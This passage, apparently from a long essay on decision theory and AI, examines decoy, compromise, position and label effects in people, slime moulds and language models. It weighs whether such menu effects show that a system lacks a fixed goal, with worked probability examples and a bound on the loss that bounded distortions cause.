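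The evidence that people violate IIA is stronger than the evidence that they violate regularity, as is also true for models. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, distinguishes an option's share relative to its competitor from its share of all choices. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed the relative share, but attraction and compromise effects only weakly influenced the share of all choices.

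### Wine and subscriptions

Few of these choices involved people's own money. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British supermarket chain. They chose pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, one cheaper and the other rated higher on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They inferred which other wines were on the shelf from what other customers bought in the same store on the same day, and used the average of those wines as the decoy.

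When neither wine was better than the average on both price and rating, customers split evenly between the two. The log-odds of choosing the cheaper wine rose by 0.08 nats when it was better than the average on both, and the log-odds of choosing the better-rated wine rose by 0.04 nats when that one was. Near an even split, these are increases of about two percentage points and one percentage point. Devine and colleagues estimate that such a shift toward the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over three months for the choices they examined.

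The decoys weren't randomly assigned, though the analysis controlled for the number of wines, the day of the week, and the average price and rating. The inferred shelves also omit any wine that nobody bought, so they miss the purest decoys, which are wines that nobody wants. Customers had 5 to 20 wines to choose from and may not have compared most of them. The effect of a decoy that a customer notices could be larger than one or two points.

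An experiment by Kato and colleagues might have settled the matter, but it is hard to interpret. They worked with a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. About 3,500 artists who offered two plans received an email encouraging them to add a decoy (a more expensive plan with no extra rewards), and 467 others received no email. Only 4.4% of the first group added such a plan, compared with 0.9% of the second. Estimating a decoy's effect on sales requires dividing the difference in sales between the groups by this 3.5-point difference in uptake, which greatly magnifies any noise.

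The experiment adds little to the wine data. Over the whole sample, the estimated effect on sales fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.054). It was significant for artists in the middle half by previous sales, and Kato and colleagues describe the effect for this group as an increase of about 5.7%. But their coefficient is 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which taken literally means that sales rose more than three hundredfold. An estimate that large probably reflects noise, or some effect of the email other than through the decoy. These artists also gained subscribers rather than earning more from each one, and a test of which original plan people chose gave the opposite result to the one Kato and colleagues had predicted.

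People do show the same kinds of menu effect as models, but the size varies widely. The attraction effect is often between 10 and 25 points in choices designed to produce it, but it is absent or reversed with fruit and jelly beans, and a point or two in the supermarket. In log-odds, the decoy moved the students in Simonson's experiment by about 0.55 nats for the beer and 1.1 nats for the car, compared with at most 0.08 nats for the wine. Buchanan and Foster measured an average shift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 that was also about 1.1 nats, although their third option was worse than both of the others. This puts the model at the top of the human range. The comparison is rough, because the human figures pool people with different tastes, while the model's come from a single chooser.

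### Whether inconsistent people do worse

The decoy experiments provide almost no evidence about how much the effect harms people, partly because the options are usually nearly equal in value. In the gambles that Frederick and colleagues used, a 73% chance of $197 is worth $143.81 on average and a 28% chance of $516 is worth $144.48. Anyone the decoy moved from the first gamble to the second gained 67 cents in expected winnings and took on more risk. Other kinds of research are needed to find out whether inconsistent people do worse.

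The best-known evidence that less consistent choosers do worse financially comes from a 2014 paper by the economists Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman. In their experiment, more than a thousand Dutch adults each made 25 choices about how to divide money between two risky prospects. The economists scored how closely each person's choices fitted a single stable ranking. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, even after they allowed for income, education and family structure.

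The link between consistency and wealth is a correlation, and a third factor could explain it. A careful person, for example, may both answer consistently and save regularly. The task also measured consistency in general, not susceptibility to context, because it varied the prices of the two prospects between choices and included no decoys. Someone could do well on it and still be swayed by a decoy into choosing a more expensive subscription plan. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that inconsistency is harmless. It is equally hard to reconcile with the claim that inconsistency makes effective action impossible, since the less consistent households were poorer on average but still earned, saved and ran their affairs.

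Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig took the opposing view in 2016. They searched the research literature for evidence that violating norms of coherence harms people, and found very little. In their view, coherence is a poor general standard of good judgment, and people often do well by ignoring it. But studies in this field don't normally record how participants do at anything outside the experiment, and neither Huber and colleagues nor Simonson did. The lack of evidence could therefore mean that incoherence is harmless, or that hardly anyone has measured the harm.

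Another way to check whether a context effect hinders people is to see whether they lose it with practice. The economist John List tried this at a sports-card show, in a study published in 2003. He gave people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since chance decided who got which, about half should have wanted to swap. Ordinary visitors swapped much less often, while professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. The visitors' tendency to favor what they already held is a context effect, though not a menu effect. List concluded that trading experience brings people closer to the behavior standard economic theory predicts.

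The wine data show a similar pattern. Devine and colleagues found a marked attraction effect among infrequent wine buyers, while frequent buyers stayed close to an even split regardless of the other wines available. The frequent buyers may have learned to ignore inferior wines, or they may have picked up their usual bottle without comparing anything, which would remove the effect without making them better choosers. Devine and colleagues add that an app's ratings may not match what regular buyers think of a wine. If so, some of the wines counted as decoys in the analysis did not seem inferior to these buyers.

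These findings weaken the human counterexample, which works only if the same people show context effects and are good at reaching their goals. If the effects fade among dealers and regular buyers, the people who are best at something may also be the most consistent at it, and the inconsistent students in a decoy experiment would not represent them well.

Doctors are a useful test because they are experts whose decisions matter. In 1995 Redelmeier and Shafir described a patient with osteoarthritis of the hip to a group of family physicians. Some could start the patient on one particular drug or on no new drug, while others could also choose a second drug. In violation of regularity, the share who started no new drug was 19 percentage points higher when there were two to choose from, apparently because some physicians found it hard to decide between them.

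At least 19 in every 100 of these physicians would therefore have decided differently if they had seen the other menu. They were practicing professionals working in their own field, so expertise does not always remove context effects. The patient was hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inconsistency does harm. It could well do some, because a patient who would benefit from either drug is worse off with neither.

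### An organism without a brain

Context effects do not require anything like human thought. Hasan and colleagues list reports of the attraction effect in monkeys, cats, hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and even slime moulds. The slime mould report is a 2011 experiment by Latty and Beekman on *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no brain or nerves. Light harms it, so choosing between rich food in the light and poorer food in the dark means trading food quality against safety, much as a shopper trades quality against price. Latty and Beekman found that its preference between two such patches could change when they added a third, inferior one.

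The same species is good at getting food. Nakagaki and colleagues showed in 2000 that it can find the shortest route through a maze between two food sources. It is hard to think of a simpler example of something goal-directed that makes inconsistent choices.

The slime mould's survival shows only that inconsistent foraging has not been harmful enough to wipe out the species. Natural selection tolerates many traits that reduce fitness, particularly when removing them would reduce it more. Results from one species also may not hold in another. In *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, 50 people each completed 400 trials of a task based on one that had shown a decoy effect in macaques, but they showed no reliable effect.

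### Three claims about the human case

People who appeal to human inconsistency may be claiming that inconsistent people succeed, that inconsistency does not make them less successful, or that context effects come from a different mental process from the one that pursues long-term goals. Each claim needs different evidence, and only one has enough evidence to support it.

Some people who choose inconsistently still reach their goals. The physicians are the clearest example. The shift in their choices was so large that a good number of them must have been inconsistent, yet all of them had completed a long training and held demanding jobs. The Dutch households with low scores are another example. These cases are enough to support the weak form of the human counterexample, that context effects do not rule out goal pursuit. The attraction effect is fragile, but this argument only requires that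 some capable people show some such effect.

The strong form of the human counterexample, that inconsistency does not lower success, is a plausible guess that the evidence does not establish. In the wealth data, inconsistency goes with lower wealth, though this is only a correlation, and some effects fade with experience, as one would expect if people learned from their losses. Arkes and colleagues searched for demonstrations of large and general losses from inconsistency and found none. A reasonable reading is that inconsistency does people some harm, but usually too little to stop them from reaching ordinary goals. The harm may be close to zero for decoys, which mostly move people between options they like about equally.

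It is plausible that context effects and the pursuit of long-term goals depend on separate processes. A student in a decoy experiment makes one quick choice, while someone who wants to become a surgeon or win an election can make plans, write them down, take advice and correct mistakes over many years. If hasty judgment produces context effects and careful planning does not, the effects are weak evidence of how well a person pursues a distant goal.

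Some research suggests that time and thought reduce the attraction effect. Kato and colleagues cite studies in which the effect was stronger among people who rely on intuition, stronger after a tiring mental task, and weaker after a sugary drink. The finding about tiredness is not very secure, because a 2016 replication by 23 laboratories found that such tasks had almost no effect on self-control. Crosetto and Gaudeul provide better support in a later paper, which found that the attraction effect declines as people revise their first choices.

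But Simonson's students showed a stronger attraction effect when they expected to have to defend their choices, and they also took longer over the questionnaire. When he asked students to think aloud, those who chose the target or the middle option made more elaborate and more difficult decisions. The physicians, too, were using the professional judgment that they use to keep patients well. Deliberation seems to reduce the effect when people reconsider what they want, and to increase it when they look for a reason that others will accept. These findings don't fit a clean division between a part of the mind that decoys can influence and a part that pursues goals. A direct test would have to measure people's susceptibility to decoys and then follow their progress toward a goal for months or years, and none of these studies did so.

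## How a system with a fixed goal can produce context effects

A utility maximizer that is unsure how good the other options are can treat a decoy as evidence about them, even though the decoy seems irrelevant because almost nobody wants it. Adding the decoy may then change the system's choice by changing its beliefs, while its goal stays the same. So a menu effect alone doesn't show that a system has no fixed goal.

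### A decoy as evidence

Suppose the values of three laptops, A, B and D, are independent, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chooser wants the most valuable laptop and knows nothing else about them. When offered A and B, it expects each to be worth 1/2, so it tosses a coin. The shop then adds D. The chooser can see that A is better than D, though not by how much, but it cannot tell how B compares with either.

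A is now the better of two independent draws. The chance that both draws fall below some value *a* is *a*², so A's value has density 2*a*, and its expected value is

∫₀¹ *a* · 2*a* d*a* = 2/3.

D, the worse of the two, has an expected value of 1/3. B stays at 1/2 because the chooser has learned nothing about it. An expected-value maximizer therefore picks A every time. Adding D has raised its probability of choosing A from 1/2 to 1, which violates regularity, even though its goal stayed the same. The theorem about menu-independent tastes doesn't apply because adding D changed the expected values the chooser acts on.

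The chooser is right to switch to A. Three laptops can be ranked in six equally likely orders. A beats D in three of them, and in two of those three A also beats B, so given that A beats D, the probability that A is better than B is 2/3. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) derive this result in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* and compare it to the Monty Hall problem. A chooser that ignored the decoy and kept tossing a coin between A and B would get an average value of 7/12 instead of 2/3.

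The effect disappears when the chooser knows the values exactly. If A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.6, learning that A beats D changes neither value, and the chooser takes B with or without D. Partial knowledge weakens the effect. A chooser that knows only B's value, *b*, takes A when *b* is below 1/2 without D, or below 2/3 with D, so the decoy changes its choice only when *b* is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the chooser already knows that A is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, seeing A beat D raises its estimate of A from 0.5 to only about 0.507.

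A decoy of this kind matters most when the chooser is uncertain and the options are close in value, as the idea of surface violations would suggest. People seem to follow the same pattern. In *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) varied the gap in expected value between the options. The attraction effect persisted when the choice had consequences, but it disappeared when the gap was large. This is one of the few direct tests of whether decoys affect clear preferences.

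If D is worse than both A and B, the expected value of each rises to 5/8, and the chooser stays indifferent. This fits the hiring experiment, where adding a candidate worse than both others made little difference. It does not readily explain the large shifts that Buchanan and Foster measured after adding a portfolio worse than both, at least for models that had rated the original two about equally.

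The example also depends on how D got on the menu. If the shop made D by taking A and worsening it a little, A would beat D whatever A was worth, so beating D would be no evidence of A's quality. Experimenters usually make decoys this way. The decoy nurse in the hiring experiment, for example, had one year less of each qualification than the target. A maximizer that knew this would ignore her. If it took her for an ordinary applicant, it would mistakenly show the decoy effect.

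### Comparing is easier than calculating

Real options have several attributes, and a chooser who can read all of them may still be unsure of each option's overall value. Howes and colleagues model this with gambles. Their chooser starts with a prior belief about what gambles are usually like and makes two imperfect observations of the menu. First, it estimates each gamble's value, with random error. Second, it compares each pair of gambles to see which has the higher probability of winning and which has the higher prize. It combines these observations with its prior belief to calculate each gamble's expected value, then chooses the gamble with the highest.

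Howes and colleagues tested the model on an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. In one of his problems, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. Someone who multiplies exactly and cares only about average winnings will take the second gamble with either decoy. Few people can do that multiplication at a glance, but anyone can see that 83% and $12 beat 78% and $10. That comparison is evidence about which gamble is worth more, and it favors the one that beats the decoy. In about 20% of Wedell's matched pairs of problems, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time choosing the one that beat it.

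When Howes and colleagues set the calculation error to zero in their simulations, the reversals disappeared. They became more common as the calculation grew noisier and less common as the comparisons grew less reliable. A chooser that used both the noisy calculation and the comparisons earned more on average than one that used the calculation alone. A decoy with a lower prize than either gamble, but no closer to one than to the other, had no effect on people or on the model. The model's final fit to Wedell's results was off by only 1.2 percentage points on average, but Howes and colleagues had adjusted three parameters to the same data.

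The model produces the compromise effect because it multiplies an option's probability by its prize, and two middling values tend to have a larger product than a high one and a low one. For example, 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, but 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09. It produces the similarity effect as in the example of the two buses, because near-identical options split the choices that one of them would have had. If we assume that haste makes comparisons less reliable, the model also fits an experiment in which people had between two and eight seconds to look at the options and showed weaker attraction and compromise effects when they had less time.

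The model does less well with options that people can see but not choose. It predicts that an unavailable superior option will reduce the share of the option it beats. One lottery experiment found this, but in a study of consumer goods, unavailable options raised that share in four of five conditions. In a third study, the direction depended on whether people knew beforehand that the option was unavailable, a difference the model cannot easily represent. Howes and colleagues also have not derived some other known patterns from the model, such as people treating gains and losses differently. Hao and Lewis (2024) extended this work and found that differences in how individuals rank the attributes partly explain why some people's choices reverse and others' do not.

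A maximizer that learns from seeing option A beat decoy D should still prefer A after D is removed, so the same decoy should not be able to reverse its choice repeatedly. *Learning What to Want*, which argues that values themselves depend on context, uses this prediction against accounts in which the menu gradually reveals stable values, and cites evidence that context effects can recur. This objection is strong if the chooser has a good memory. It is weaker if the chooser forgets or makes a new noisy estimate each time, and it hardly applies to a language model that sees each menu in a new conversation with no record of the last.

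### Menus that somebody put together

In the laptop example, the chooser learned from how the options compared. A chooser can also learn from which options are offered. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses an example that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or fish, and orders fish. The waiter then says that there are also frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak.

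The customer has stable tastes, for example valuing a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a bad steak at 0, and a belief about how good the kitchen is. If a good steak and a bad one seem equally likely, ordering steak is worth 5 on average, so fish is better. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve snails, so seeing them on the longer menu might raise the estimated chance of a good steak to 90% and the average value of ordering steak to 9. The customer then picks steak from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, which breaks Sen's contraction condition even though the values of 10, 6 and 0 have not changed. In one of Sen's examples, a woman accepts a new acquaintance's invitation to coffee but goes home when he adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, because she has learned something about him from the extra option.

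The same reasoning can produce a compromise effect. Suppose a shopper does not know how good a camera she needs, but thinks her needs are about average. If shops stock what their customers want, the middle of the range is probably about right for her. When the shop adds a more expensive camera, the middle moves up and so does her choice. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* traces this kind of explanation to work by Wernerfelt, Prelec and Zettelmeyer in the 1990s. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, shows that it can hold in a market where firms respond to the inferences shoppers draw. His model yields both the compromise effect and choice overload, in which a larger selection puts people off buying.

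Such inferences explain a large part of the human effect, at least for the products studied in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997). Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt asked people where they thought the available products stood in the whole range from cheap and basic to expensive and good. From the answers, they calculated how large a context effect inference alone would produce. It came to two-thirds of the average effect they observed, so something else produced the remaining third. Inference also accounted for about half of the variation between product categories.

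Menus carry this kind of information only if whoever compiled them knew something that the chooser does not. If the chooser knows that a computer generated the menu at random, they can learn nothing from it about quality or other people's tastes, so the explanation predicts no effect. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) raise a related objection to Kamenica's account, which is that the attraction and compromise effects also appear in many experiments where nobody is trying to sell anything. A defender can reply that people bring habits from shops into the laboratory. That would explain the effects, but it would mean that people are following a habit that usually works well, rather than maximizing in the experiment itself.

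### Bargaining inside one agent

The explanations so far assume one scale of value and imperfect knowledge. De Clippel and Eliaz instead model a person as two selves who must agree on a choice, each with a fixed and perfectly known ranking of the options. Each self gives an option one point for every available option that the self ranks below it. Every option therefore has two scores, and the person chooses the option whose lower score is highest.

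One self ranks the laptops by weight (A, D, B) and the other by screen (B, A, D). When only A and B are on offer, each laptop gets one point from one self and none from the other, so they tie. Adding D changes the scores as follows.

| Laptop | Weight self | Screen self | Lower score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A wins outright, though neither self's preferences have changed. If the shop adds a very light laptop with a tiny screen instead of D, A comes second in both rankings and wins again, which is the compromise effect.

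The rule cannot produce a similarity effect. Because it uses only the order of the options, it treats a laptop that is one gram lighter than A, with a screen one millimeter smaller, the same as the very light laptop with the tiny screen. In a similarity effect, A would lose customers to the similar laptop, but under the rule A wins outright. An added option also cannot make the rule choose A over B if both selves rank B higher. Each self would give B at least one more point than A, so B's lower score would be higher than A's.

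This last property limits context effects to cases where the selves disagree, but they may disagree about something important. A rule based on rankings doesn't account for how much is at stake, so a trivial third option could settle a conflict between two aims that both matter a great deal. If a system's context effects came from this kind of bargaining, they need not be surface violations.

Other ways of settling the conflict produce other effects. *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes an introvert and an extrovert sharing one head. The introvert ranks staying home first, a walk with a friend second, and a dinner party last, while the extrovert has the opposite order. If the extrovert has more influence, they may choose the party when the only alternative is the walk. Once staying home is possible, going to the party requires a much larger sacrifice from the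 introvert, and the walk becomes the fair choice. The post uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Luce and Raiffa had described an arbitrator who similarly changes a settlement when one party's best possible outcome gets worse.

The post leaves open whether this explains the decoy effect. It can't explain the effect of a standard decoy as long as the outcome if the two sides fail to agree stays the same. A laptop that both sides consider worse than A doesn't raise either side's best possible outcome or add a better compromise, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't change.

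*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, by Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), finds a similar difference between two rules for a chooser with limited attention and a fixed ranking of the options on each attribute. The first rule gives an option credit only for the attributes on which it comes first. It cannot produce the attraction effect unless the new option also changes which attributes the chooser considers. The second rule gives an option credit for its rank on each attribute, even when it isn't first, and averages that credit. It can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. With three options, one that comes second on every attribute always earns a third of the credit, so the two extreme options share the other two-thirds and cannot both earn less than the middle one. The pattern of context effects can therefore help show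 how a chooser combines its rankings, but all of these patterns are compatible with rankings that never change.

### What counts as the same option

A quicker way to reconcile any menu effect with maximization is to count "A with D on the menu" and "A without D" as different options. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the chooser picks from each menu and 0 to everything else, the chooser always maximizes utility.

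Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain why this always works. A consistency condition compares choices from menus that share options. If each option's description includes its menu, no two menus share an option, so a violation is logically impossible.

The rescue succeeds by making the term "maximizer" empty. The utility function only restates past choices, so it can't be used to predict what the system will choose from the next menu. A thermostat, a skilled investor and a person choosing by dice would all count as maximizers. Such a function is useless to both sides of the dispute about AI risk, because nobody can infer from it whether a system will pursue some outcome in new circumstances.

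The example of the polite dinner guest shows that forbidding all redescription would also be a mistake. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let an analyst treat choosing the same option from two menus as different acts only if the acts differ in some feature that the chooser cares about. In Sen's version of the example, the guest chooses from a tray of apples and pears. Taking the only apple counts as the same act whether there are four pears or five, but taking one of two apples counts as a different act.

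This restriction makes the claim testable again. If politeness explains the guest's choices, an extra pear should make no difference, so a guest who takes the only apple whenever there are exactly five pears is following some other rule. Any set of choices passes the test if the analyst treats every pair of menus as different, while treating all menus as the same brings back the ordinary conditions. The analyst therefore needs to draw the distinctions from independent knowledge of the chooser rather than inventing them afterwards to fit the choices.

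That knowledge has to come from outside the choices. Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that an apparent violation of consistency always means that either the chooser is inconsistent or the analyst has not described the options as the chooser sees them. An observer can therefore conclude that the chooser is inconsistent only by assuming that the description is right.

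Redescribing the options is a plausible way to explain the decoy effect in people. Someone who expects to defend a purchase may value "A, which clearly beats D" more than A alone, because the comparison gives them a reason for their choice. If so, the effect should grow when people must justify themselves, and in Simonson's experiment it did. This explanation is harder to apply to a shopping agent. When a user asks for the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, only price matters. An agent that picks a more expensive product because of its place on the page is not consistently pursuing what the user asked for, though it may be maximizing something else.

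### Why the effects do not identify a maximizer

The explanations above weaken the case that a system with menu effects is not a maximizer, but they do not support the conclusion that it is one. Howes and colleagues go too far when they conclude that preference reversals are evidence that "people are value maximizing". In their own discussion, they say that maximization is not required and that many cruder ways of combining comparisons with noisy estimates would produce the same reversals.

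Some models in psychology produce the attraction effect without calculating expected value. In one that Howes and colleagues describe, the options form a network in which each suppresses the others, most strongly those it resembles. As the decoy weakens, the option most similar to it grows stronger. If maximizers and such networks both show the effect, the effect is weak evidence of which kind of system produced it. Decoy effects in language models are similarly ambiguous, since they could come from sensible inference under uncertainty, from patterns in human text, or from a quirk of how the models process a list.

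If a context effect comes from uncertainty about the options' values, it should shrink as the values become easier to work out and disappear when the chooser learns that someone added the decoy deliberately. In the hiring experiment, warning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the decoy effect did not reduce it on average. This is some evidence that the effect in these models does not come from sensible inference, although a chooser may understand a warning and still be unable to act on it.

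Position effects are harder to explain as maximizing. An agent might reasonably assume that a list puts the best items first, as search engines try to do, and this could explain part of the shopping agents' preference for the top row. But the preference largely persisted when the agents were told to ignore position, and the row Gemini chose most often changed with a model update, not with any change to the pages. Random error in evaluating the products doesn't explain position effects either, because it would make an agent miss the best product equally often in every position.

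Label effects are the hardest context effects to explain with a fixed goal. A letter that an experimenter assigns at random carries no information about the option, so the noisy-evaluation model cannot explain why it would affect the choice. De Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining rule is immune to framing by assumption, so relabeling the options cannot change its choice. A system that always takes the option labeled "A" could still be described as maximizing, if we say that it values whatever is called "A", but AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page on the arguments that link consistency to avoiding losses, gives this as an example of behavior that does not look goal-directed.

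## What a context effect costs the system that shows it

A system that picks an option because of its label is probably making a mistake, but the mistake may be small. Choosing the second-best laptop loses little value if the best is hardly better. Whether a context effect is a surface violation therefore depends on its size compared with the differences in value between the options.

### A bound on the loss

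Suppose that each option *a* has a fixed value *u*(*a*), and that the context adds a distortion *c*(*a*, *M*), where *M* stands for the menu and the way it is presented. The system picks the option with the highest total, *u* + *c*. If the distortion never exceeds δ in size, up or down, the system loses at most 2δ per choice. To prove this, let *b* be the best option on the menu and *a* the one the system picks. Then

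*u*(*a*) + *c*(*a*, *M*) ≥ *u*(*b*) + *c*(*b*, *M*), so

*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*) ≤ *c*(*a*, *M*) − *c*(*b*, *M*) ≤ 2δ.

With values from 0 to 100 and δ = 3, the system might take an option worth 50 over one worth 55, but never over one worth 57. No context can reverse a gap above 6. Context can reverse a gap just below 6 only if it favors the worse option and counts against the better one, each by nearly 3.

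The same reasoning covers a series of choices if *u* is the true long-run value of each action, meaning the total the system would get by taking that action now and choosing perfectly afterwards. Each mistake then lowers the best total still achievable by at most 2δ, and these reductions add up to the whole loss, so over *n* steps the system loses at most 2δ*n*. The bound is only useful if *u* includes later consequences. For example, a climber who skips clipping in to the rope saves a few seconds. If *u* counted only those seconds, a tiny distortion could lead to a fatal fall. Including the fall in *u* makes the difference in value between clipping in and skipping it so large that a small distortion cannot change the choice.

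For long tasks the guarantee is weak. With δ = 3, seventeen steps allow a loss of 102, more than the full range of a scale from 0 to 100. Guaranteeing a loss below 6 over a thousand steps would require a δ of 0.003. Actual losses will usually be much smaller than the limit, since in many choices no other option is close in value to the best one, and many contexts favor the better option.

Language models choose partly at random, so their context effects appear as changes in probability. A shift of 0.3 nats moves a 50% chance of choosing the better option to 57% or 43%, depending on its direction, but lowers a 99.3% chance only to 99.1%. A shift of *s* nats changes a probability by at most tanh(*s*/4), which is about 7.5 percentage points for 0.3 nats and 24.5 for 1 nat. Even the small drop from 99.3% to 99.1% makes the model choose the worse option about a third more often, which is serious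 if that option is a disaster.

### Do the effects shrink as the gap grows?

The bound assumes an underlying scale *u*, but whether language models have such a scale is part of the dispute. Any choices fit the formula if δ is large enough, because one can set every *u* to zero and explain every choice with *c*. The formula is informative only if δ is small compared with the differences in *u*. In that case, context effects should become rarer as the gap between the options grows, and eventually disappear. If they are just as common between clearly unequal options, they are not surface violations.

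Buchanan and Foster ran this test for position effects. They showed seven open models pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, meaning that position decided the choice. The models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. They did it in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. The average strength of preference, with position averaged out, fell across these three groups from 6.1 nats to 4.2 to 1.8.

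This is the pattern that surface violations should produce, at least for snap judgments about portfolios, where the models had to answer with a single letter. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason first, the position effect grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.63 nats in Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning also made that model respond more strongly to return, which offsets part of the increase. The extra return needed to cancel its position effect still grew from roughly 4 percentage points to 14.

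Converting nats into return also changes which models look most affected by an added portfolio. In nats, Gemma 4 was the most affected (about 2.7) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (about 0.16). But one more percentage point of return moves Gemma 4's log-odds by around 1.5 nats and Llama's by only 0.04. The added portfolio therefore distorted Gemma 4's choices by the equivalent of about 2 points of return and Llama's by more than 4. The conversion is rough because it uses averages, but it shows that a small shift in nats can mean that a model responds weakly to everything, including value.

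Training can reduce these distortions. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a specified utility function, with penalties for position and menu effects. In the better of the two resulting models, adding a portfolio to the menu distorted choices by the equivalent of about a tenth of a percentage point of return.

In other tasks, a single scale does not describe the models' choices well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models judge pairs of jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model with one scale and independent noise usually chose X over Y and Y over Z, it would choose X over Z at least as often as it made either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B instead chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather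 than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

In nearly every combination of model and task, such violations were larger than noise would produce, and they remained when the wording and order stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and use a different one each time. In the car dilemmas, their estimate of the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

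One could still average such rankings to get a *u*, but *c* would then have to account for the differences between them. If they differ on whose life to protect, δ is large and the loss bound offers little reassurance.

The bound also covers only the options that a system compares. A shopping agent that buys from the first page of results can miss a far better product on the tenth, even if its comparisons are only slightly distorted.

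### A classifier whose answers can be checked

Portfolios and moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so any estimate of the loss depends on an estimate of *u*. Rajput and colleagues instead used sorting texts into categories, which does have right answers, to measure the loss from violations of IIA in Jev, the commercial decision model whose odds changed with every added option. Jev receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option.

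The texts were messages from bank customers, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. For each text, Rajput and colleagues started with two options, the right answer and the wrong answer to which Jev gave the highest probability. They then added a third option, such as a topic from an unrelated field, a label similar to one of the original two, or a paraphrase of the wrong answer. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls.

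On the customer messages and assistant requests, the added option shifted the log-odds between the original two by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, depending on its type. These figures are root mean squares after removing random variation of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Paraphrases had the largest effect, but even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log-odds by at least 0.20 nats. Rajput and colleagues measured the shifts only on contested texts, the roughly one quarter of all texts where both original options had received at least 5% of the probability.

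Jev's top answer changed mostly on the contested texts. Adding an option that was not a paraphrase changed the top answer on 5–6% of all bank messages, compared with 1% when Rajput and colleagues repeated the call without changing it. On contested messages, adding such an option changed the top answer 14–16% of the time. Contested messages were about a third of the bank messages, so they account for well over three-quarters of these changes. Adding a paraphrase changed the top answer on 15% of all bank messages and 31% of contested ones.

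Jev's accuracy hardly changed, from 85.5% with two options to between 85.3% and 86.1% with three. If about one answer in twenty changes while accuracy moves by less than a percentage point, the changes must have corrected about as many errors as they introduced. One would expect this if most of the changes were between answers that Jev rated almost equally.

Longer lists reduce accuracy more. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list to 255 options with unrelated labels, the shift reached 1.02 nats and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. When they added the other labels from the same set before any unrelated ones, the shift was only 0.80 nats and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Some loss is expected with so many more wrong answers available, so the distortion doesn't account for all of it.

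They also tried asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each option and taking the one with the highest probability of "yes". This method satisfies IIA almost perfectly, since adding options moved the relative scores by no more than 0.02 nats. But it was right 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from a list. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% when choosing from a list.

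The menu-independent method may have done worse because it gave up useful comparisons between options, like the chooser in Howes and colleagues' model that relied only on its noisy calculations. A yes/no question also differs from a list in other ways, so the experiment does not prove this. In another comparison, Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately, was slightly more accurate than Jev on contested texts with two options (74.7% against 72.9%) but less accurate with 255 (57.8% against 62.7% with unrelated padding). Violating IIA doesn't guarantee better answers. When Rajput and colleagues read the probabilities of the listed labels from a small general-purpose model, an added option moved the odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, and the model was right on only 54.9% of contested texts with two options.

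Jev's violations are the best-documented case of surface violations in an AI system, because they show clearly in its odds but hardly at all in its accuracy. But Jev classifies texts and does not pursue goals. Each answer is separate, so one error cannot lead to another, and every wrong answer counts the same. The study covers only one version of one model and does not measure how large the shifts are on uncontested texts.

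### Money pumps and Afriat's index

The traditional argument that inconsistency is costly is the *money pump*, in which a trader exploits the inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. Starting with C, they pay a cent for B, another for A, and a third to get C back. They are now three cents poorer, and the trader can start again.

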